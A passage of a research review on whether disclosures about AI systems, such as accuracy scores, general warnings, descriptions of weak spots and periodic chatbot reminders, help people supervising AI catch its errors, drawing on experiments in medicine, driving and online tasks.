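- With partial disclosure, they could see each system's accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did well in tests and badly in use.
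- With full disclosure, they could also see the quality of the data behind each system, which identified the good ones with certainty. Only one group of 30 people had this, in the market with nine bad systems.

The table shows the chance, calculated from these figures, that someone who hands over a problem gets a correct answer. The researchers assumed that people working alone would answer correctly about 55% of the time.

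| Bad systems out of ten | Picking at random | Picking a high accuracy score | Picking a system known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Without any information, delegating is worthwhile only in the market with three bad systems. With accuracy scores, it is also worthwhile in the market with six bad systems. In the market with nine, a person who sees only accuracy scores should work alone, because three of the four systems with high scores are bad.

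Accuracy scores changed which systems people picked but had no clear effect on how often they delegated. The scores cut the odds of handing a problem to a bad system by about 91% when the market had three bad systems, 60% when it had six and 55% when it had nine. Out of every ten problems, participants got about 1.2 more right when there were three bad systems and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine, the gain was small enough to be chance. Although the score was a single imperfect number, its benefit almost entirely offset the effect of doubling the number of bad systems from three to six.

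People without any disclosure overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. Thirty rounds of feedback did little to correct these estimates.

Participants given full disclosure could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, and they almost never picked a bad one, but they delegated only 57.7% of the problems. They lost 147 coins on average by solving the rest themselves, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30. This implies that they got roughly half of the problems they kept right, no better than chance. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, lingering distrust and dislike of risk as possible reasons, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

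Erlei and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion that light, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complex, fully detailed ones, though they may be right. In the one market where they tested both full disclosure and disclosure of accuracy alone, full disclosure added about three correct answers per ten problems compared with no information, while accuracy alone added 0.3. Full disclosure also consisted of just two ratings that people could read by hovering over an icon, so nobody had to read anything long or complex.

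The researchers assigned people to conditions, so the evidence for the label's effect in this setting is fairly strong. But the setting was artificial. Participants were mostly unfamiliar with the tasks and played for small sums. Prices were fixed, no seller could game the test, and participants could trust the labels completely. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad. If a product answers yes-or-no questions wrongly 85% of the time, users can do very well by choosing the opposite answer.

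### Which conditions hold for someone supervising an AI at work?

The disclosures that worked gave simple information, such as a letter grade, an octagonal label or a score. People could compare sellers because they all used the same scale. Someone other than the seller had usually verified the information, or could. People saw it when they had a choice to make, such as which restaurant to eat at.

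Disclosure can be simple for the radiologist whose hospital has already bought the nodule software. The company could put its main results on one page, even if the full instructions are long, though those instructions may not reach her. There is also some verification, since most medical AI needs an outside assessment before sale in the EU.

Making results comparable is harder. If one company tests its detector on clear scans from a research hospital and another uses ordinary scans from busy clinics, the first detector may score higher even if it is worse. A common test would help, but it would encourage companies to tune their products to the test. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie similarly warns that a report card for health insurers might lead them to focus on the grade, and that one grade can't suit customers who want different things. One hospital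 choosing a detector may want as few missed cancers as possible, while another may want fewer false alarms because it lacks the staff to follow them up.

The last condition is mostly unmet, because the radiologist can't take her scans to a different detector. But disclosure could still help her even if she never reads it. The hospital's purchasing team can choose between detectors if it sees comparable figures before it signs the contract. A published weakness might also push the company to fix the software, just as the octagonal warning labels pushed some food companies to change their recipes.

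Her one remaining choice is how far to rely on the software for the scan in front of her. An overall accuracy score helps only a little with that. If the software is right on 90% of scans, she doesn't know whether this scan is one of the other 10%. And if she is like the fully informed participants in the experiment, she may overrule the software too often even when she knows how accurate it is.

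## Do general warnings that an AI can be wrong change how people use it?

A general warning can make people more doubtful about an AI's answers, but there is little evidence that it helps them tell which answers to doubt. A line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may be the only disclosure many chatbot users see. Experiments on such warnings have had mixed results.

### From doubt to a different decision

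Acting on a warning, the last of the six steps from label to safe behaviour, has several parts of its own when the product gives answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it against another source, checking it successfully, and changing a decision as a result. (A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by an AI.)

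Suppose a hospital's chatbot wrongly tells a patient that she may eat before a scan. The notice under the chat makes her doubt the answer, so she checks the hospital's website. She reads the page for a different scan by mistake, which also says she may eat, so she eats breakfast. Another patient distrusts the chatbot so much that he ignores whatever it says. He avoids the error without checking anything, but he would also have ignored a correct answer.

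Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for a practical task, such as choosing a car or answering a medical question. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked its answers, and two whether they doubted them. When a warning fails, it is therefore often unclear whether people never doubted the AI, doubted it without checking, or checked and relied on it anyway. Of the measures in the review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, while source citations and descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. But only three of the studies tested a general warning, and the results of one were more favorable to warnings than the review suggests.

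### Warnings that changed little

The least encouraging result comes from *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two possible diagnoses for each. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other diagnosis, and could switch. One group also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it.

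The title claims more than the trial can support. The students were already hard to influence. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. They also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so neither switching nor staying was clearly a mistake. The trial therefore can't show whether warnings prevent errors, or what effect they have when trust is high.

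The estimate is also imprecise. The warning could plausibly have cut the odds of switching by more than half or multiplied them by more than two and a half. Starting from 15.3%, that gives a range of very roughly 8% to 32%. There was also a hint of a benefit among students who kept their diagnosis. Of those with the warning, 60% explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

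In other experiments, medical users did make mistakes by following AI. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 novice medical students significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Neither experiment tested a warning, but a warning could help people like these more than it could help students who mostly ignore the AI.

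Users also can't count on experience to correct misplaced trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people who received no feedback on their answers found an assistant that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. This is a good reason to give users some information in advance, but the same general warning on both assistants wouldn't help users tell which one was reliable.

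Lowering trust may not be enough either. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 people in total. In the first, participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. Some then saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, which had no detectable effect on how much they trusted AI or how far they agreed with the article's claims. Before reading the article, others read a 174-word passage about why AI-written text can be biased or false. They trusted AI less afterwards, but the article influenced them just as much.

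The second experiment gave the warning a better chance of working. The article now cited invented experts and statistics, and the warning before it explained that AI tools can make up such evidence. Trust fell again. The article's influence may have fallen slightly too, but the change was not statistically significant. A 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it gave the main criticisms of the theory. Participants who got both the warning and the correction ended up with about the same views as people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

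Spearing and colleagues think that the warned participants probably didn't know enough economics to find the flaws themselves. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the participants had reached the first step but couldn't complete the third. The survey may also have been a poor test of the disclaimer, because people filling in a ten-minute survey have little reason to look anything up, so telling them to check important information was unlikely to have much effect.

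### Warnings that helped

Two other experiments give general warnings more support. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people 18 questions with answers by an older ChatGPT model. A third of the answers were true, a third contained small fabrications and a third large ones. For roughly half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

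In Nahar and colleagues' study, the warning raised the share of small fabrications that people recognised from 25% to 32%, and of large ones from 48% to 57%. Ratings of the true answers hardly changed. This is what a good warning should do, and it counts against the worry that general warnings only make people suspicious of everything. But the researchers asked participants to rate each answer's accuracy, which strongly prompted them to think about it. Someone using a chatbot to plan a trip gets no such prompt. The warning also didn't stop people from liking or sharing false answers.

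*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) came closer to measuring decisions. The researchers recruited 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers selected the advice so that about half of it was wrong for the logic questions. One group got plain advice. A second got the same advice with a standing disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third got advice with highlighting on words where the model's output was uncertain, and a fourth got advice that implied its answer without stating it.

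The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The ratio is the first column divided by the second, calculated before rounding. A higher ratio means people were better at telling good advice from bad.

| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
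| Standing disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer, the simplest measure, did best. People who saw it resisted wrong advice more often and took right advice at least as often, and only their ratio was significantly higher than with plain advice. People who saw the other two versions tended to take less of both right and wrong advice. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, which understates the result for the disclaimer.

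This result is still fragile. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task under any of three definitions of following advice. Across both tasks, Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with plain advice 12 times, and one comparison was significant (p = 0.04). With that many tests, chance alone will produce such a result fairly often. The disclaimer also had no significant effect on how many logic questions people got right in the end.

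The experiment took most people about ten minutes, which is probably too short for them to get used to the disclaimer and start ignoring it. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer may work best for new users or for a tool that people use only occasionally. In *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* (*Tech Policy Press*), Irfan (2026) predicts that most people will stop noticing labels on AI-made content, and proposes that regulators require companies to test whether people understand a label. Both are reasonable guesses, but neither source measured what happens after months of use.

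### When more doubt means more mistakes

The sceptical radiologist found four cancers that the software had missed but dismissed seven of its correct marks, and so did worse than before. The size of this danger depends on how often the AI is right, as another invented example shows. An AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. A human reviewer catches 40% of the errors but wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 right answers. A general warning from the company makes her more suspicious of every answer, so she catches 50% of the errors but wrongly overrides 8% of the right answers. If the company instead gives her information that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones, she catches 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides only 2% of the right answers.

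| | AI errors that remain | Right answers made wrong | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer without a warning | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Reviewer with a general warning | 25 | 76 | 101 |
| Reviewer with information that helps her discriminate | 15 | 19 | 34 |

The calculation assumes that overriding a right answer always produces a wrong one, and that catching an error always fixes it. The first assumption is pessimistic, because a careful reviewer who doubts a right answer may check and confirm it. In that case the warning slows the review but adds no error.

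Under these assumptions, the warning helps the reviewer catch five more errors, as intended, but it also leads her to change 38 more right answers to wrong ones. Because the AI gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, each additional percentage point of right answers she changes cancels out the benefit of catching another 19 percentage points of the errors. Even without the warning, her employer would have had fewer errors using the AI alone.

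The same warning would help with a less accurate AI. If the AI got 500 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the warning would reduce total errors from 320 to 290. It would reduce errors whenever the AI was wrong in more than about 29% of cases. This makes it risky to generalise from experiments like Bo and colleagues', where about half of the logic advice was wrong and extra suspicion therefore had little downside. A warning that worked there by making people more sceptical of all advice could do harm with a product that is right 95% of the time.

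Counting all errors equally can be misleading, though. In the example, the warning prevents five missed errors but spoils 38 answers, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 7.6 times as much harm as a spoiled answer. That could be true in cancer screening, if most spoiled answers mean that a healthy patient comes back for another scan. A hospital might sensibly choose the warning for that reason, but it should expect more work as well as fewer missed cancers.

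Some evidence suggests that trust involves this kind of trade-off in practice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbots for information search, people who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Lawmakers have also required repeated notices to stop people from becoming too attached to chatbots. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

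Adults get less protection than minors under California's SB 243. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the general rule requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. An earlier version of the bill would have required reminders every three hours for everyone, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Nebhnani, in *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?*, describes SB 243 as a retreat from a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots away from minors unless companies proved them safe. New York also requires reminders every three hours, The State News (2026) reports.

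The reminders are meant to make people less dependent on a chatbot by keeping them aware that it has no feelings. There is an indirect case for this. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to a comparison group that used no AI. It hypothesised that the more human a chatbot seems to people, the more it affects their relationships with other people. If so, a reminder that makes the chatbot seem less human could weaken the effect. But that is a second hypothesis built on the first, and the experiment didn't test reminders.

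Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends regular reminders over one-time notices, but says they should explain the system's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. SB 243 requires much less. Its reminder to take a break does give teenagers a specific action, but it resembles the "use less or stop" labels that had the weaker effect on behaviour in Purmehdi's analysis. A teenager who chats for an hour at a time, several times a day, might never see the reminder.

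The main objection to reminding users that a chatbot isn't human is that they already know. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo point to several studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots while fully aware of what they were. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment, so a reminder could bring them closer to it. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel more alone and, the researchers warn, contribute to suicidal thoughts in extreme cases.

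Studies of users support parts of this argument. Namvarpour and Chang (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that teenagers who knew their companion was artificial could still feel guilt, obligation, grief or distress. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant told a chatbot, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because there seemed to be no one else. This shows that knowing one is talking to an AI can hurt, but the participant knew without being reminded, and the remark doesn't show that a notice every three hours would make the sadness worse.

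Both sides agree that timing matters but disagree about the right timing. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment forms. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo see the most danger in those same conversations and want research on when to pause the reminders. A trial that varied the timing could settle much of this disagreement. Without one, California's three-hour interval is a guess. The argument that users already know they are talking to an AI is stronger for adults who seek out a companion than for young children, who may be less clear about this.

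### Marketing that contradicts the warning

A company that warns about its product usually advertises it too. Suppose the brochure for the nodule software promises "expert eyes that never get tired", while the manual says that results may be inaccurate. A radiologist who has read both could easily take the brochure as the real description and the warning as a legal formality. Blanchard and colleagues argue that when companies promote a tool as reliable or already vetted, they encourage users to treat its output as checked, which suppresses the doubt the disclaimer should raise.

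Companies do oversell AI. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, launched a crackdown called Operation AI Comply. Blanchard and colleagues cite a $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay, which claimed without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer, and a settlement with Evolv, which sold an AI security scanner as a weapons detector. The scanner failed to detect handguns, and the company removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. These cases concerned the truth of the advertising, so the Commission didn't have to find out whether the claims had made customers ignore a warning.

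Experiments have not yet shown that general warnings change how people use AI. Spearing and colleagues gave one group a 169-word passage that praised AI and described companies' safeguards, much like promotional material. It did not change people's trust in AI or the influence of the misleading article. But one short passage is a poor substitute for years of advertising, and nobody in that group saw a disclaimer as well.

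Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, did combine the two, by adding phrases such as "experts recommend" to short texts with and without disclaimers. The phrases had no clear effect. But the survey had only 52 participants, who rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Their ratings averaged 3.12 out of 5 even for texts without a disclaimer, so we can learn very little from them.

A warning might even make people trust AI more. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific texts written by AI. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but readers found the text more credible after a notice about either AI's strengths or its limitations. One of Todkar's respondents gave a possible reason, saying that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

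## Does telling people where a system fails help them catch its errors?

Telling people specifically where an AI fails can help them catch its errors, but not consistently. It has worked best when people saw the information next to the relevant case and could have judged that case correctly on their own. The evidence is weaker for lists of weaknesses that people read in advance, as in a manual, and in one driving experiment such a list may have done some harm.

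### Descriptions of an AI's weak spots

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online to classify 30 items each. Depending on the task, the items were hotel reviews that might be fake, satellite images or photographs of birds. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and the rest saw the answers and, for some items, a sentence about how the AI performs on items of that kind, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

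The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items. The other ten items came from two weak spots, where it was right 40% and 20% of the time. In the review task, the weak spots were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. The descriptions appeared only beside these ten items.

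People with the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds, although the true gain on birds could plausibly be close to zero. There was no clear difference on satellite images, which people classified about 90% correctly without help. But the descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with showing people only the AI's answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

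The three tasks had two weak spots each, and the descriptions clearly helped people catch errors in only one of the six, the woodpeckers. People working alone could tell the two species apart fairly well. Those shown the AI's answer did significantly worse because they trusted it, and the description removed most or all of that harm. People caught the AI's errors on satellite images without any prompting.

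The result for hotel reviews is odder, because even with the descriptions, participants averaged fewer than the 22 out of 30 they would have got right by always accepting the AI's answer. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the other ten would have got 26 right. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. A plainer instruction, such as "choose the other answer for short reviews", might have worked better, though nobody tested one.

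The researchers also think the descriptions made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. This would be a benefit, since a general warning tends to make people doubt all of the AI's answers, but the evidence is thin. Both groups with the AI did better on these items than people working alone, and the experiment didn't establish a difference between the two AI groups.

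This was also an easy test for disclosure, because the sentence appeared when participants were deciding. They didn't have to remember it or work out whether it applied, unlike a radiologist who has read about blur in a manual.

### One accuracy figure at the start, or one for each case

In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues varied the kind of information people received. Their 272 participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and found out after each one whether they were right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

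| What participants saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, plus a notice at the start that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer, plus the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, plus the AI's accuracy for similar people and overall | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, by one or two correct judgements in 40. This supports a narrower claim than Behzad and colleagues' conclusion that any information about the AI's performance improves results. The notice at the start, the only pure upfront disclosure, made people more likely to follow the AI but had no detectable effect on their scores. The researchers collected data from the group without the AI separately and randomly assigned people only among the other four groups, so differences from the first row are less reliable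 than they look.

Seeing the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people could also mislead participants. The researchers chose the AI's errors so that both figures were low for half of them, as they should be when the AI is wrong, and high for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, participants who saw either figure followed fewer of the wrong answers when the figure was low but more of them when it was high.

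Information about where a system fails is itself a prediction, and people will trust it when it is wrong. Behzad and colleagues estimated the AI's accuracy for similar people by training a second, simpler model on the first one's mistakes. The second model correctly predicted whether the first was right only 66% of the time. A manual has the same weakness if the company has tested its product on too few kinds of cases.

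### Hearing about failures and meeting one

A supervisor can also learn about failures from experience. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then practised with an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, while the other half used one that never failed.

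In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been told about failures, 80% didn't notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. Three faults later the aid missed another one, and this time 22% of the first group and 18% of the second didn't notice in time. The first group seems to have learned from a single real failure what it hadn't learned from the warning.

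But practice with missed alarms didn't help the students reject a wrong diagnosis. For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. A fifth of those who did so had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the training used wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. The researchers therefore recommend practice with failures of every function. By the same logic, a radiologist who has practised with nodules that the software missed may be no better at rejecting its false marks.

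The students who had only heard about failures had received a general warning. Nobody had told them how often the aid stayed silent, or about which faults, so the experiment doesn't show that experience works better than detailed disclosure. The experiment was also small, and the students had no career or patient at stake. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) later found, in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that failures affected people more strongly than good experience with an aid did, which supports the idea that experiencing failures matters. A trainer who can choose the failures can make use of this effect, but in ordinary work one bad failure in the first week could put someone off a good system.

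### A list of limits, or a lesson about responsibility

Drivers have a problem similar to the students'. Many new cars can hold their speed, their distance from the car ahead and their place in the lane, but the driver has to take over in conditions these systems can't handle. An owner's manual lists many pages of such conditions, such as bad weather, worn lane markings, roadworks and vehicles of an unusual height.

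In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared two training videos for advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). One presented a range of situations in which the systems might fail. The other stressed that the driver is always responsible, and used two example situations to show what happens to a driver who is watching the road and to one who isn't. The videos were about equally effective at teaching people when to rely on the systems, and both lowered trust in situations where the systems might fail.

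The list had side effects, which DeGuzman reports in more detail in her doctoral thesis, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023). Drivers who had seen it trusted the systems slightly less, even in situations where they work well. Right after the video, they were also more inclined to take control whatever the situation, but this had faded several weeks later. Two people who had never used the systems, one of whom asked "what's the point?", said they would now avoid them altogether.

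Two others, by contrast, said that after learning where the systems fail, they would feel more comfortable doing something else while driving in situations that weren't on the list. One called this a metaphorical "green light".

The online study measured only what people said they would do. DeGuzman and Donmez followed it with a driving simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). Of its three groups, totalling 47 participants, one saw a video about limits, one saw a video about responsibility, and one had no training. All drove a simulated car that alerted them when they looked away from the road for too long. Each met eight situations in which the car had to slow down to avoid a crash, and in half of these the automation couldn't brake hard enough by itself.

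Drivers with the responsibility training took fewer long looks (three seconds or more) at a distracting task than drivers who had learned the list of limits or drivers with no training. In the thesis, which covers 40 participants, they took 75% fewer than untrained drivers, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. Drivers who had learned the list of limits took over more slowly than either other group.

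The slower reaction may be due to chance, since each group had only about 15 people and the researchers measured many things. If it is real, it may be because drivers with a list in mind first check whether the situation is on it. The experiment also doesn't clearly show that general advice works better than specific information, because the responsibility video contained worked examples and its benefits were larger in the kinds of situation that the training had covered.

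The lesson about responsibility is also more useful for driving than for reading scans. A driver who watches the road will see the stopped lorry, whichever limit kept the car from braking. The radiologist is already looking at the scan, and telling her to be careful with every scan doesn't help her decide which ones need more time.

### When a list gives false reassurance

Some drivers took the list to mean that they could rely on the system in every situation not listed. Cabrera and colleagues think their descriptions produced a milder version of this reaction, which they hadn't expected. Whether the reaction is dangerous depends largely on how many of the system's errors the list covers.

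Suppose the nodule software misses 100 nodules in 2,000 scans, and the radiologist has time to read 200 of the scans slowly. She finds 60% of the missed nodules on a slow reading and 30% on a normal one. Without disclosure, she has to pick the 200 scans at random. If she knows that blur causes misses, she picks the 200 blurred scans, but she may then relax and find only 10% of the missed nodules on the clear ones. The table shows how many of the 100 she finds (all figures are invented).

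| | 60 of the misses are on blurred scans | 30 of the misses are on blurred scans |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 33 | 33 |
| Disclosure, normal care with clear scans | 48 | 39 |
| Disclosure, less care with clear scans | 40 | 25 |

If blur accounts for 60 of the misses, the disclosure helps even when she relaxes, but if blur accounts for only 30, she finds fewer nodules than she would have without the disclosure, even though it is true. A company that discloses a weakness should therefore also say roughly what share of the known errors it explains. "Blur accounts for about a third of missed nodules" is a much better warning than "the software misses more nodules on blurred scans", because the radiologist can see from it that most misses have other causes.

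### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A course about AI is a more ambitious form of disclosure than a list or a video. The best-known test of people who have taken one is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). The trial's 44 physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and these errors lowered their scores.

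Physicians whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Since only half of their recommendations had errors, their reasoning score in those cases was probably about 28 points lower, twice the average difference. The gap was this large even though about 30% of participants didn't consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

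Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that the trial shows the ordinary effect of bad information. Physicians also make worse diagnoses when they receive a wrong laboratory result, but that doesn't show a bias in favour of laboratories. To show automation bias, researchers would have to find that physicians checked the AI too little or believed its advice more readily than the same advice from a colleague.

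The objection is a good one, and a related trial strengthens it. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models worked through similar cases, some with a model and some with conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Good advice may therefore raise scores about as much as the planted errors lowered them.

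A physician who scores 85% with good advice and 57% without any would average 71% over the six cases if she spotted all three planted errors and relied on her own judgement in those cases. That is slightly below what the physicians with flawed advice scored, even though she followed no wrong recommendations. The comparison is rough, because scores with the model's unaltered help differed between the two trials (85% and 71%). Some of Qazi and colleagues' physicians almost certainly did follow wrong advice, but without a group that had no AI, the trial can't separate the harm of following bad advice from the loss of good advice.

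The trial can't show whether training protects physicians, because every participant had taken the course, although people sometimes cite the result as evidence that it doesn't. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, or 30. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of reminders and similar prompts, has the same limitation, because all 72 physicians had received AI training. The first trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, which matters to a hospital that plans to rely on such a course.

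Anyone designing a disclosure also needs to know what caused the drop. A reminder to check the advice could help if physicians failed to check it, but if they checked and still couldn't see that it was wrong, they needed more medical knowledge or a better source to compare it with. In the related trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who had its help, so those physicians may have rejected or overlooked some good advice.

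### What makes the information useful

Even a long course couldn't have taught the physicians which three recommendations were wrong, because planted errors have no pattern to disclose. Specific disclosure helps only if a system's errors cluster in cases that the overseer can recognise, as they do if the nodule software has trouble with blurred scans. If the software also misses nodules for reasons that nobody can see on the scan, the company can report how often this happens, but the radiologist can't use the figure to choose which scans to read again. In the 1,000-case example, information that helped the reviewer tell good outputs from bad ones halved her total errors, from 68 to 34. Disclosing more detail won't achieve this if the detail doesn't help her tell them apart.

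People also need to be able to act on the information. Participants could correct the AI's mistakes on woodpeckers because they could already tell the birds apart. With fake reviews, they knew the AI was weak but had no good way to judge the reviews themselves. A warning about blurred scans is much more useful to an experienced radiologist, who can look again, than to a junior doctor who wouldn't recognise the nodule on a second look. Telling the junior doctor to ask a colleague to read blurred scans would be better.

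More detail soon stops helping. Cabrera and colleagues recommend disclosing only failures that are common or serious, partly because people start to ignore messages they see constantly. The driving studies suggest the same. DeGuzman cites earlier research in which drivers forgot limits they hadn't experienced, and in her own online study only three of the 25 people who used the systems over the following weeks reported running into a limit. The radiologist probably needs only the two or three items that account for most of the misses, though a full list may still belong in the manual for the hospital's technical staff.

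Information about a weakness is more useful when it arrives with the case. The software could measure the blur on each scan and show a warning only when there is enough to matter, so the radiologist wouldn't have to remember anything. Users would still need to be told in advance what the warning means and how often it is wrong. But none of these experiments tested the usual situation with a manual, in which a professional reads about a specific weakness once and first encounters it weeks later. By then, the radiologist may also be less attentive, even if she remembers the manual well.

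Practice can partly make up for that delay. In Cabrera and colleagues' review task, people with the descriptions began at about the same accuracy as people who saw only the AI's answers, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each item. They seem to have needed time to learn how to use the descriptions. Medical educators have begun to combine explanation with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise.

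A hospital could similarly give each radiologist 50 old scans with known results before it starts using the nodule software, which would take perhaps an afternoon. The set would need both blurred scans on which the software missed a cancer and clear ones on which it marked a harmless spot, because the students' experience of one kind of failure helped them so little with another. It would also need plenty of scans on which the software was right, or the radiologists might learn to distrust it more than they should.

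## Why can a well-informed supervisor still miss errors?

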